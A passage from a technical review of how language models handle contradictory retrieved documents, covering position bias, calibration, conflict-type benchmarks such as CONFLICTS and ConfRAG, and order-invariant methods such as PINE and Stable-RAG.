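| Qwen3 8B | 75.2 | 15.9 | 0.7 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76.8 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 11.7 |

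If a model answers a question correctly only when the correct page comes first, it has followed the first page in both orders (primacy). If it answers correctly only when the correct page comes second, it has followed the last page in both orders (recency). The two middle columns give the number of questions with each pattern, and most models show some of both. On average, about four in five answers that changed with the order followed the first page.

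Llama and Phi-4 changed their answers equally often when the page order was swapped, on about a quarter of the questions, but Phi-4's accuracy gap was twice Llama's because its changes went mostly in one direction. Qwen3 8B followed the first page in 146 of its 152 changes, which looks like a simple preference for whichever page comes first.

Qwen3.5 9B changed 105 answers when the two documents swapped places, following the first document on 62 questions and the last on 43. Han and colleagues describe the model as close to treating the two documents symmetrically, because its gap of 2.1 points was not significant. No fixed preference for one position can produce both kinds of change, so the effect of order must also depend on what the documents say.

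Worst-case accuracy (right in both orders) averaged 67.7 percent, almost 15 points below the figure for the favourable order.

### Confidence under contradiction

To calculate the calibration error in the first table, Han and colleagues took the larger of the two probabilities as the model's confidence, sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence, and averaged the mismatch in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\,\big|$$

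Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in group $m$ and $n$ is the number of answers. Confidence was off by about 6 percentage points with only the correct page and by about 46 with only the incorrect page. In the latter case, right answers no longer had higher confidence than wrong ones, so a confidence threshold would not have filtered out the false answers.

Contradiction had little effect on confidence. Adding an incorrect page after the correct one lowered average confidence by 5 points and accuracy by 9. Adding it before the correct one lowered confidence by 6 points and accuracy by 20. Compared with the incorrect page alone, putting the correct page before it nearly doubled accuracy but barely changed average confidence. The researchers conclude that confidence often reflects which document dominates the answer rather than whether the documents disagree, so they also trained a separate detector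 to decide when a model should abstain.

Putting the incorrect page first doubled the average calibration error, but Meditron3's calibration error was lower in that order (0.022 compared with 0.048). Meditron3 still got more answers wrong when the incorrect page came first.

One of the questions was whether exercise can lower cholesterol. Qwen3 8B answered yes when the supporting page came first and no when the opposing page came first, and its confidence rounded to 100 percent both times. Some flips are therefore not close calls that any small change in the prompt could have reversed.

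The example also shows a weakness in the test, which allowed only yes-or-no answers. The supporting page says that the right workouts raise HDL, the protective kind of cholesterol, and lower triglycerides. The opposing page says that exercise doesn't "directly" lower cholesterol. Both could be true, and a good answer would explain the difference.

### Detecting the contradiction in either order

In *ECON*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024) asked language models and smaller specialized classifiers whether pairs of passages conflicted. They found that most of the verdicts were sensitive to passage order, even though contradiction is symmetric, and therefore averaged every score over both orders.

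A language model wrote the passages in each pair to support either the same answer or different answers to a question. When people checked 200 pairs, the majority judgment matched the intended label for 92 percent. On paragraph-length passages, GPT-4 recognized 71 percent of the contradictory pairs, compared with 55 percent for Llama 3 8B and 24 percent for GPT-3.5. The models rarely reported a contradiction where there was none, so their main error was missing real ones.

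If a model recognizes a share $r$ of contradictions on average over the two orders, it recognizes between $2r - 1$ and $r$ of them in both orders. For GPT-4, this range is 43 to 71 percent. These models are now old, and the newer ones in Naphade's GroupQA tests recognized about 90 percent of contradictions, though on different material. By the same formula, a model that averages 90 percent could recognize as few as 80 percent in both orders.

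Cheng and colleagues also had models explain their reasoning while answering questions from contradictory passages. Claude 3 Haiku sided with one passage without giving a reason 38 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the larger Claude 3 Sonnet. A passage's position could influence such a choice without the explanation showing it.

### Opposite preferences under the same prompt

Other experiments contradict Han and colleagues' finding about which document has the advantage. The clearest disagreement is within a single study, *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), which examined whether models prefer reliable sources to unreliable ones. Ahdritz and Kleiman used GPT-4o to write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so no model could have known the answers from training. The documents imitated sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica,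 the New York Times, Reddit and a fan fiction site. In one task, a reliable and an unreliable document gave slightly different figures for the same fact, such as an agency's budget. The prompt labelled each source with a web address and included irrelevant documents, along with an instruction to discard less trustworthy sources.

They then compared accuracy with the reliable document placed before the unreliable one and after it, using 600 questions for each of 12 source pairings. Going by the midpoints of the published confidence intervals, Llama 3.3 70B was on average about 14 points more accurate when the reliable document came first, while GPT-4o was about 10 points more accurate when it came last. The effect was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 pairings for Llama and in 8 for GPT-4o.

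Gemma 3 27B and the reasoning model o3-mini usually had no significant preference. But Ahdritz and Kleiman shuffled the documents at random instead of swapping each pair, so their figures compare accuracy on different sets of questions and can't be used to count how many answers would flip. For o3-mini, the number of flips between right and wrong must be small, because each one requires a wrong answer in one of the two orders. Its average error rate was below 5 percent in ten of the twelve pairings, so the error rates in the two orders add up to less than 10 percent, and no larger share of questions could flip this way. Gemma's error rate ranged from 13 to 40 percent, so it could have changed many answers in both directions with little effect on its average, as Qwen3.5 9B did.

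### Recency with claims from users and documents

In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) found that models tended to favor the last text. They tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on 1,221 common-sense questions and 1,319 school mathematics problems, all multiple-choice. Before each question, the prompt could contain a claim from the user, a claim from a document, or both. A typical pair was "The answer is bank, I assume" and "The answer is department store, documents say."

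To measure each source's influence, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how the odds of a correct answer change with each factor. For the user's claim, the document's claim and the model's own memory, this gives an odds ratio ($OR$), which is larger when a correct source raises the odds of a correct answer more. They turned the three ratios into shares, so that the document's share, for example, is

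$$D\% = 100 \times \frac{OR_{\text{document}}}{OR_{\text{memory}} + OR_{\text{user}} + OR_{\text{document}}}$$

The medians over all the models, in percent, were:

| Order before the question | User's share, common sense | Document's share, common sense | User's share, mathematics | Document's share, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document, then user | 29.1 | 21.7 | 28.1 | 19.9 |
| User, then document | 19.9 | 35.8 | 16.6 | 38.0 |

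The claim that came last, immediately before the question, had more influence. On both sets of questions, changing the order was enough to reverse which source mattered more, even though most models favoured documents on average across the orders.

These shares are not flip rates, and the regressions pool contradictory claims with agreeing and single ones. Five of the nine kinds of prompt in each regression contained at most one claim, so they were the same in both orders, which probably reduces the measured effect of order. A user's guess next to a one-line report of what documents say is also very different from two retrieved pages, and a model may have learned to treat what a user says as part of the request.

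### Primacy with the question at the end

*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, September 2026) tested Gemma 4-e4b, a small open model from Google. Each prompt contained two short texts followed by a question. The texts recommended different one-word answers, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", two ways of managing a project.

Fitch used four versions of every prompt so that each of the two words appeared both first and last, and both as an older official guideline and as a recent team update. This balancing matters because a model may prefer one word to the other. In a pilot without it, word preference produced a false effect several times larger than the effect of position in the main comparison with source descriptions.

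Let $e$ be the logarithm of the probability of "Waterfall" divided by the probability of "Agile". The position effect is half the difference between the average $e$ when the Waterfall text comes last and when it comes first:

$$\text{position effect} = \tfrac12\left(\bar e_{\text{last}} - \bar e_{\text{first}}\right)$$

A preference for the word "Waterfall" raises both averages equally and cancels out. A negative result means primacy.

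The ten variants of the prompt contained the same disagreement and differed only in how they presented it. The result was negative in all ten, ranging from −0.17 to −0.88. If nothing else favoured either word, the model would choose the one in the first text with a probability of 54 percent at −0.17 and 71 percent at −0.88.

The wording of the two texts accounts for part of the range. With neutral labels and no repeated trigger phrase, primacy was 0.88 when the texts were identical except for the answer and 0.64 when they were phrased differently. Fitch points out that each figure for differently phrased texts averages over two ways of assigning the wordings, and this averaging could itself weaken the effect.

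The texts' descriptions of their sources influenced the model more than order did. In the variant with the cleanest measurements, presenting one text as a recent update and the other as an official guideline had an effect of 1.05 in favour of the update, compared with 0.27 for position. The study covers only one model and 13 word pairs, all from project management, so its results are weak evidence about other systems. Still, it clearly shows primacy with the question at the end of the prompt.

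### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The set-ups differ in several ways at once:

| Contradictory texts | Place of the question | Form of the answer | Favoured text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages on health | Before the texts | Yes or no | First, in all six models |
| Invented documents in different styles | Not shown in the printed prompts | Short answer or "I don't know" | First for Llama, last for GPT-4o, usually neither for Gemma 3 and o3-mini |
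| One-line claims from a user and a document | After the texts | Letter of an option | Last |
| Short recommendations | After the texts | One of two words | First, in Gemma 4 |

The choice of model matters, because Llama and GPT-4o had opposite preferences with the same kind of documents and the same instructions. But no model family always favours the same position. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B favoured the first page in the health test, yet both are among the 27 models that, as a group, favoured the last claim. Li and colleagues report the effect of order only for the whole group, so these two could be exceptions. That seems unlikely to explain the difference, since 25 of the 27 were Llama or Qwen models.

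A more promising explanation is that models favour the text nearest the question. This fits the health test, where the question came first and models favoured the first page, and the test of user and document claims, where the question came last and models favoured the last claim. It also fits what Cuconasu et al. and Zhang et al. found about the best position for a single document containing the answer.

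However, models don't always favour the document nearest the question. Gemma 4 favoured the text furthest from the question, and in *RAG-Stress* a false passage did the most harm when it was furthest away. Llama and GPT-4o had opposite preferences in the same prompt, so wherever the question stood, one of them must have favoured the document further from it.

The answer format does not correspond to the direction of the order effect either. Han and colleagues and Fitch both compared the probabilities of two words and found primacy, while Li and colleagues compared those of option letters and found recency. A general preference for "yes" can't explain the health results, because it would apply equally in both orders.

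Answer format may affect the size of the order effect. All four studies required a single answer, and Ahdritz and Kleiman counted an answer as wrong if it gave both figures. Han and colleagues also switched off the reasoning that two of their models normally produce before answering. These experiments can't show whether a model allowed to write a longer answer would report both sides regardless of document order, or only the side presented first.

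Similarity between the texts also seems to affect how strong the preference is more than which position it favors. Fitch found a stronger preference for the first text when the wording matched, but Li and colleagues used claims that were at least as similar to each other and found that the last one had the advantage.

Position may matter most when the documents differ little in other ways. GPT-4o's preference for the later document averaged about 18 points when the unreliable source was Reddit, which the models relied on more than the other unreliable sources. It fell to about 2 points when the unreliable document was a rambling text with no named source. Llama's preference for the earlier document also fell, from about 17 points to 11. In Gemma 4, labelling one of two identically worded texts as an official guideline and the other as a team update reduced primacy from 0.88 to 0.57.

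The four studies compared different models on the same prompts, different wordings in one model, and different source labels in several models. None changed the question's position in the prompt while keeping the models and contradictory texts the same, and none compared a forced choice with a free answer. They also did not isolate the effect of text length, although the health test used web pages and two of the others used texts of about a sentence.

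HealthContradict could be used to test the effect of the question's position directly, by having the same six models answer the same 920 questions with the question after the pages instead of before them. The 11-point advantage should move to the second page if models prefer the page nearest the question, and stay with the first if they prefer whichever page comes first. At the flip rates already measured, 920 questions are enough to detect a gap of about 3 points in a single model, so either result would be easy to recognize.

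## Tests on contradictory pages from the real web

In most experiments on contradiction, a researcher or a language model wrote the conflicting text, and either one document was false or there was no reason to prefer either side. Real pages disagree for more varied reasons. A page may be out of date or wrong, experts may hold different views, or the question may have several correct answers. A model that always picks one side, or always reports both, will handle some of these cases badly.

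In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) found contradictory pages for as many as 25 percent of unambiguous questions.

*WikiContradict* (2024) was an early test with natural contradictions, using 253 cases that Wikipedia editors had flagged. Five models received two contradictory passages at a time, and people made over 3,500 judgements of the answers. All five had trouble writing an answer that reflected the conflict, especially when noticing it took some reasoning. But each case has only two short passages, whereas a search assistant handles about ten long pages, some of them irrelevant. GroupQA also uses web pages, but all its questions have yes-or-no answers.

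### What a good answer looks like

In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue that the right response depends on why the pages disagree. Their benchmark, CONFLICTS, has 458 queries with an average of 9.2 Google results each. It sorts the queries into five types and specifies a suitable response for each.

| Type | Example | Suitable response | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
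| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? (Pages give "10 April 1912" and "April 1912") | Give the answer without adding doubt | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? (It depends on the city) | Combine the partial answers without presenting a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Report the disagreement and summarize each side neutrally | 115 |
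| Outdated information | How many countries recognize same-sex marriage? (Pages give 35, 37 and 38) | Give the latest figure, with older ones optional | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? (One page gives the date of the last episode) | Ignore the false page | 5 |

Answers are complementary if one person could accept all of them at once, but this can be hard to judge from short extracts. For "When did Toyota first come?", search snippets give 1933, 1937 and 1955, but in the full articles these years refer to different events in the company's history.

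An invented example shows why the type matters. Someone asks how much vitamin D adults should take each day. A national health agency's 2016 guideline recommends 10 micrograms, and its 2024 guideline recommends 15. The right answer is 15, perhaps with a note that the agency used to recommend 10. "Sources differ between 10 and 15 micrograms" would be a poor answer, even though the pages support it.

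The same person then asks whether vitamin D prevents colds. A 2016 study found fewer colds among people who took it, and a 2024 study found no difference. The dates are the same as before, but a new study doesn't replace an old one the way a new guideline does. A good answer reports both results and any difference between the studies that might explain them. For instance, the participants in the first study may have been short of vitamin D to begin with.

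Preferring the newest page would therefore fail on the second question. It could also fail on the first if a blog post from 2026 repeated the old figure. If the two guidelines came from different countries, both figures could be current.

### How experts labelled CONFLICTS

Cattan and colleagues took their queries from earlier collections likely to produce conflicts, such as collections of questions about fast-changing facts and of disputed yes-or-no questions. They found some kind of conflict, including complementary answers, in 65 percent of the queries but warn that this mix does not represent ordinary searches.

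Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled each query independently and discussed their differences, and a third expert reviewed the result. The annotators worked from the most relevant 512-token section of each page. To speed up the comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a separate answer from each page. The annotators could use these answers as hints or ignore them. They could choose "Other" if no type fitted, but never did.

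Cattan and colleagues found only five cases of misinformation in CONFLICTS, and suggest that search engines keep most misleading pages out of the top ten results. CONFLICTS therefore provides almost no evidence about how models handle false pages. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes about 1,000 misinformation cases, on which GPT-5 scored 61.5 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.6 percent. But to get that many, Yang, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 write false evidence, so this part of their collection also tests models on invented contradictions.

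### Recognizing the type of conflict

In the first task, a model received the query, the search results and definitions of the five types, and had to name the type. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 65.3 percent, and Qwen 2.5 72B did worst, with 53.1 percent. Always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35 percent.

*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower this time, at 60.7 percent, possibly because Google had changed the model or because the pages were joined differently in the prompt. On a subset of 406 queries, the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0 percent, compared with 61.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Letting the newer model reason for longer lowered its score to 66.7 percent. The newer model is therefore better at recognizing why sources disagree, but it is still unreliable.

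Khatri and colleagues also tested 11 "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. These scored between 50 and 67 percent. Publication dates had no measurable effect on their performance, which is surprising because one of the types is defined by time. The models may recognize a question whose answer changes, such as how many countries recognize same-sex marriage, without comparing the dates of the pages, which would be enough to name the type but not to choose the current figure. Sensitivity to the order of the sources varied widely among these models.

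Complementary answers and conflicting opinions were particularly hard to tell apart. When Khatri and colleagues broke the choice into yes-or-no questions, one decision model labelled 89 of 102 conflicts of opinion as complementary. It tended to classify all the answers as potentially correct even when the pages took opposite sides.

### Writing a suitable answer

In the second task, the models wrote answers with citations. Cattan and colleagues scored each answer on whether it suited the type of conflict, whether it contained the correct answer (for types that have one), and what share of its factual sentences the pages supported. They compared four prompts. The table gives averages, in percent, over five models, one of which they tested with and without extended reasoning.

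| Prompt | Suits the type | Contains the correct answer | Supported sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and pages only | 64.5 | 89.6 | 94.6 |
| Name the type first, then answer in a second step | 73.5 | 89.3 | 93.6 |
| Name the type and answer in one step | 71.2 | 89.6 | 94.4 |
| Correct type supplied | 88.7 | 89.2 | 94.1 |

With the plain prompt, over a third of the answers did not suit the type of conflict, although the pages supported nearly all the sentences, so checking citations alone would have missed the problem. Scores rose by 9 points when the model named the type in a separate step, and by 24 when it was given the correct type. Part of the larger gain may come from the test itself, because the judge scored each answer against the response expected for that type, and the prompt had told the model the type.

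The averages hide large differences between types. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning:

| Type | Plain prompt | Type named first | Correct type supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated or false information | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

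With the plain prompt, Gemini usually failed to present disagreements between experts or studies neutrally. Naming the type of conflict first doubled its score on these questions. They make up a quarter of the benchmark, so this improvement alone added about 9 points to the overall score. The overall gain was only 8.3 points because scores fell on other questions, including a drop of 3.7 points on questions whose pages agreed.

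The value of this prompt therefore depends on what people ask. Suppose a share $s$ of questions concerns conflicting opinions and the pages agree on the rest. The change in the overall score is then

$$37.1\,s - 3.7\,(1-s)$$

which is positive only if $s$ is above about 9 percent. That threshold is uncertain, since the loss on agreeing pages amounts to only about six answers, but the benchmark's gain would clearly shrink in a service where most questions have settled answers.

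Cattan and colleagues examined 40 unsuitable answers from the same model. When the question was disputed, the model gave only one view or strongly favoured one. When the question had a single current answer, it often expressed doubt or listed several possibilities. Telling the model to "mention disagreement" would help with the first kind of error but could make the second worse.

### Grouping pages by their answer

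*Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) introduced the ConfRAG benchmark, which tests whether a model can work out which pages agree with each other, whereas CONFLICTS scores the finished answer. ConfRAG has 1,814 questions with an average of 9.58 web pages each, and the pages average about 2,000 words. In 57.2 percent of the questions, at least two groups of pages make claims that cannot both be true.

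The 57.2 percent is the share of questions selected for controversy whose pages contradicted each other, so it is a poor basis for estimating how often a typical user meets contradictory pages. The researchers asked GPT-4o for "controversial or commonly misunderstood questions" on subjects such as health and nutrition, and added questions from three public collections. From this combined set, they kept only the questions likely to get conflicting answers online.

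GPT-4o also extracted an answer and reasons from each page and grouped the pages by answer. Two people reviewed every question, with a third to settle disputes. The models then received five random pages for each question and the correct number of groups, which a deployed assistant would not have. They had three tasks:

- *answer clustering*, or sorting the pages into the correct groups
- *answer coverage*, or stating the answer of each group
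- *reason coverage*, or giving the reasons behind each answer

The score for the first task is normalized mutual information, which measures how much one grouping $U$ reveals about another grouping $V$:

$$\text{NMI}(U,V) = \frac{2\,I(U;V)}{H(U)+H(V)}$$

Here $I$ is the information the two groupings share and $H$ is the information in a single grouping. Identical groupings score 1. An output that leaves out a page or puts it in two groups scores 0. All three scores run from 0 to 1. The last column gives the share of outputs that placed every page in exactly one group.

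| | Clustering | Answer coverage | Reason coverage | Valid groupings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.157 | 0.763 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.459 | 0.362 | 0.114 | 0.849 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.373 | 0.368 | 0.133 | 0.706 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.370 | 0.452 | 0.151 | 0.648 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.178 | 0.331 | 0.105 | 0.489 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.161 | 0.276 | 0.071 | 0.428 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.147 | 0.312 | 0.083 | 0.308 |
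| People (150 questions) | 0.691 | 0.510 | 0.275 | 1.000 |

Yuan and colleagues' figures suggest that formatting explains more of the gap between models and people than they conclude. They attribute the gap to difficulty in reasoning about the pages, since the best models usually produced valid groupings. If the averages include the zeros for invalid groupings, as their discussion implies, GPT-4.1 scored about 0.61 on its valid groupings (0.466 divided by 0.763), much closer to the human score of 0.69. The valid groupings may have come from easier questions, so some of the gap could still be a difference in understanding.

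The clustering score is also high for wrong answers when there are many groups. Sorting five pages into four groups means choosing one pair to put together, and every wrong pair still scores 0.79, so a high score on such questions is weak evidence that a model can group pages correctly.

Answer coverage has a different weakness, which is that it counts an answer as found if the response contains any one of that answer's keywords. For the question of whether children are more susceptible to radiation from electronic devices, the keywords for "yes" are "children", "radiation" and "electronic devices", and a response arguing "no" would probably contain all three. Keyword matching can also miss a correct paraphrase, which may be one reason people scored only 0.51.

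These problems affect one result less because it compares the same model on two kinds of question. GPT-4.1 scored 0.51 for clustering when the pages contradicted each other and 0.40 when they differed without contradiction. Pages that clearly disagree are apparently easier to sort than pages that differ in emphasis. All of these models are now old, and current ones could score much higher on ConfRAG.

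### Measuring whether an answer discloses the disagreement

An answer can cite a supporting page for every sentence and never mention that another page says the opposite. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure this directly. A language model splits the answer into $m$ short claims and checks each claim against every document. For claim $i$, let $D_i^+$ be the documents that support it and $D_i^-$ those that contradict it. The two scores are

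$$\text{CS-C} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[D_i^+ \neq \emptyset \text{ and } D_i^- \neq \emptyset\big]$$

$$\text{CS-R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|D_i^-|}{|D_i^+|+|D_i^-|}$$

The first is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. The second is the average share of contradicting documents among those that take a side. Lower is better for both. A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it, so every document can count as supporting a claim that states both sides.

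Liu and colleagues tested the method's basic step, deciding whether documents conflict, by running Gemini 3.5 Flash on 2,293 claims with documents. The model was right 93.5 percent of the time. Most of these documents come from collections of altered or ambiguous texts. On the 434 claims with real web pages about disputed questions, its accuracy was 91.7 percent.

They then had three models write three-paragraph reports from pages known to conflict, 100 for each model and prompt. The table gives the percentage of conflicting claims (CS-C).

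| Model | No mention of conflict | Told to be cautious and hedge | Detailed rules for hedging and attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51.3 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 52.7 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 53.9 | 52.0 | 55.8 |

About half the claims had documents on both sides, and instructions made little difference. With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's CS-R was 0.146. Since about half its claims were in conflict, contradicting documents made up roughly 28 percent or less of the documents that took a side on a conflicted claim. The reports therefore mostly made claims that more pages supported than contradicted.

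These results don't establish that half of each report was misleading. In the vitamin example, "The studies disagree about whether vitamin D prevents colds" is one claim that both pages support, so it scores zero. But if the report says "The 2016 study found fewer colds. The 2024 study found no difference", the method may split this into two claims and count each as contradicted by the other page. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why the detailed rules, which asked for attribution, sometimes made the score worse.

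ConflictScore also penalizes some correct answers. One guideline supports the answer "The agency recommends 15 micrograms" and the other contradicts it, so its CS-C is 1, the worst possible score. The same answer would count as suitable under CONFLICTS. ConflictScore works best for disputes where both sides deserve a mention, and it needs another step to recognize outdated pages.

Yang and colleagues measure balance differently, by estimating how much each piece of evidence contributes to the wording of a summary. When Llama 3.1 8B summarized documents about different things with the same name, the first piece contributed an estimated 69 percent. The prompts averaged about three pieces, so an even share would be about 33 percent. These estimates are weaker evidence of position bias than results from swapping the documents, but they suggest that the bias also affects longer summaries, where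 the model can include every side.

### Judges, labels and false balance

No simple text comparison can decide whether an answer presents a dispute fairly, so CONFLICTS relies on a model as judge. On 100 answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people 89 percent of the time. If its errors were equally likely in both directions, an answer set with a true score of $p$ would receive

$$0.11 + 0.78\,p$$

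and every difference between prompts would look smaller than it is. The measured gain of 9 points would correspond to a true gain of about 11.6.

A judge that prefers a certain style could instead exaggerate a gain. *ConflictRAG* (2026), which describes a system for resolving conflicts, checks for this by removing the annotations from the system's answers. The judge's correctness scores then fell by 2.2 to 2.5 percent. A bias of that size would not explain the gains in CONFLICTS, but it could explain a lead of one or two points between systems.

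People do not fully agree either. Yang and colleagues had two people rate how evenly 108 summaries used the evidence. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 agreed with each of them slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.55 and 0.56). For ConfRAG's labels, the kappa was 0.64. Small differences between models on such tests may depend on who did the labelling.

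Labels can also be wrong or go out of date. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the roughly 150 cases in which their method disagreed with the label, and judged the label to be at fault in 28. They did not examine cases where the method and the label agreed, though both could be wrong in some of these, so the method's true accuracy remains uncertain.

A more basic problem is that a test can reward a model for treating a weak claim as equal to a well-supported one. One ConfRAG question asks whether people with a cold should avoid dairy products. In a sample answer, four pages, including one from the Mayo Clinic, report no good evidence that milk increases mucus. A fifth, from the group Switch4Good, recommends avoiding dairy. Answer coverage gives both positions the same credit, and an answer that left out the recommendation to avoid dairy would score at most 0.71. The researchers had GPT-4o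 rate each page's trustworthiness when they built the benchmark, but none of the three tasks uses the rating. Yuan and colleagues themselves warn that this kind of grouping could "simulate balanced debate in contexts with established scientific consensus".

CONFLICTS can avoid this by labelling a false page as misinformation, which means the model should ignore it. But the expected response then depends on whether the annotators consider a claim false or disputed, since a disputed claim calls for a neutral summary of both sides.

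ConflictScore gives every document equal weight, so it can't distinguish a dispute between good sources from one between a good source and a bad one. In one test, a model answered correctly that chewing gum is legal in Singapore and that only importing and selling it are illegal. When the researchers told it about the contradictions in its documents and asked it to answer again, it answered that chewing gum is illegal, because that claim appeared on several pages that seemed authoritative. In a preliminary trial, asking a model to assess the trustworthiness of the documents first raised accuracy only from 85.03 to 85.19 percent.

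## Methods that reduce sensitivity to order or handle contradictions

Placing the top-ranked documents in favourable positions hardly changed accuracy in Cuconasu and colleagues' tests. Other methods combine the answers from several orders, or change the model so that order matters less or not at all.

Reducing sensitivity to order doesn't resolve contradictions between sources. A model that gives the same answer in every order could still be repeating the travel site's answer of 1847. Other methods aim to detect contradictions, resolve them, or determine when the model should decline to answer.

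### Voting over several orders

The simplest method runs the model on several random orders of the documents and returns the most common answer. It works with any model, including commercial ones, and requires one call per order.

Suppose only two answers ever appear, and the right one appears in a share $p$ of all orders. A majority of five independently drawn orders is then right with probability

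$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{5-j}$$

If each of five independent answers is correct with probability $p$, the majority answer is correct 84 percent of the time at $p = 0.7$, but only 32 percent of the time at $p = 0.4$. Voting favors whichever answer is more common, so it can make wrong answers more consistent as well as correct ones.

More votes can even lower accuracy. For example, if $p$ is 0.7 for half of a set of questions and 0.4 for the rest, a single random order gives 55 percent accuracy on average, and a vote over five random orders gives 58 percent. A vote over every possible order would have a flip rate of zero but only 50 percent accuracy, because the right answer wins on every question with $p = 0.7$ and loses on every question with $p = 0.4$.

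When a model gives more than two different answers across document orders, the correct one can win a vote without a majority. If the model answers 1874 in 40 percent of orders and three wrong years share the rest, 1874 may still be the most common answer. Paragraph-length answers are harder to count because a program first has to recognize which of them agree.

In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked models to pick the better of two responses and, as a baseline, averaged the results over both orders. On reasoning problems, this averaging raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 65.3 percent in random order to 69.0, but lowered that of Qwen 1.5 7B from 59.3 to 58.2.

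### Attention that treats the documents as a set

Document order affects a transformer's output through the causal mask and the positional encoding. If neither depends on that order, the output can't either. Wang and colleagues' method, PINE, changes both without training.

The first change lets every document attend to every other one. In the lighthouse prompt, the archive's vectors can then contain information from the travel site and vice versa, whichever comes first. The mask within each document stays the same because the model still needs the word order.

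PINE must then give the documents positions that don't come from the prompt. When document $a$ draws information from the others, PINE treats it as the last document and sorts the rest by importance:

$$\text{importance}(a,b) = \frac{1}{|b|}\sum_{i \in a}\sum_{j \in b} a_{ij}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight of token $i$ on token $j$, calculated without positional encoding, and $|b|$ is the length of document $b$. Dividing by the length keeps documents from ranking higher just because they are long. The most important document gets the nearest position. For the archive's tokens, the travel site would probably be nearest and the ferry timetable furthest away. For tokens after the documents, such as those of the answer, the method sorts all the documents in the same way.

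The proof goes layer by layer. The vectors entering the first layer don't depend on document order, and if the vectors entering any layer don't depend on it, neither do the vectors leaving that layer. This holds only if PINE replaces the ordinary attention in every layer.

Wang and colleagues tested PINE with Llama 3 70B in a setup modelled on "Lost in the Middle", where one document in each prompt contained the answer. PINE was 1.2 points more accurate than the ordinary model's average with 10 documents, but 2.0 points less accurate with 20. It protects against the worst positions but does not clearly raise average accuracy. The researchers suspect that the importance scores become less reliable when there are many documents. PINE also took about eight times as long as the ordinary model with 20 documents, although the code had not been optimized.

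An older way to get the same guarantee is to block all attention between documents and give them the same positions, but this loses information. On the full test of choosing between two responses, Llama 3 8B was 61.7 percent accurate with this method, 64.8 percent without modification in random order, and 66.7 percent with PINE.

*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, 2024) describes another training-free method, Set-Based Prompting, which guarantees that the order of chosen pieces of text does not affect the output. The paper reports only a small effect on expected accuracy. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) instead trains a pretrained model to use a new attention mask and positional encodings designed for sets. Egressy and Stühmer prove that order does not affect the resulting model's output, and report equal or better performance at the original speed. Their motivating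 cases are multiple-choice options and models that judge other models' output, so the accuracy could be different for long retrieved documents.

### Training on preferred answers across orders

Stable-RAG, by Zhang and colleagues, leaves the architecture alone and trains the model to prefer the same correct answer in different orders. For each training question, the researchers run the prompt in all 120 orders of five documents and group the final vectors, as in their analysis of how the orders diverge. They then generate one answer per group instead of 120. What happens next depends on those answers:

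| Answers across the groups | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| All right | Question not used | – |
| Some right, some wrong | Most frequent right answer | Most frequent wrong answer |
| All wrong, though the documents contain the answer | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
| All wrong, and the documents lack the answer | "I don't know" | Most frequent wrong answer |

The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, it minimizes

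$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the original model, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. The loss falls as the model raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's.

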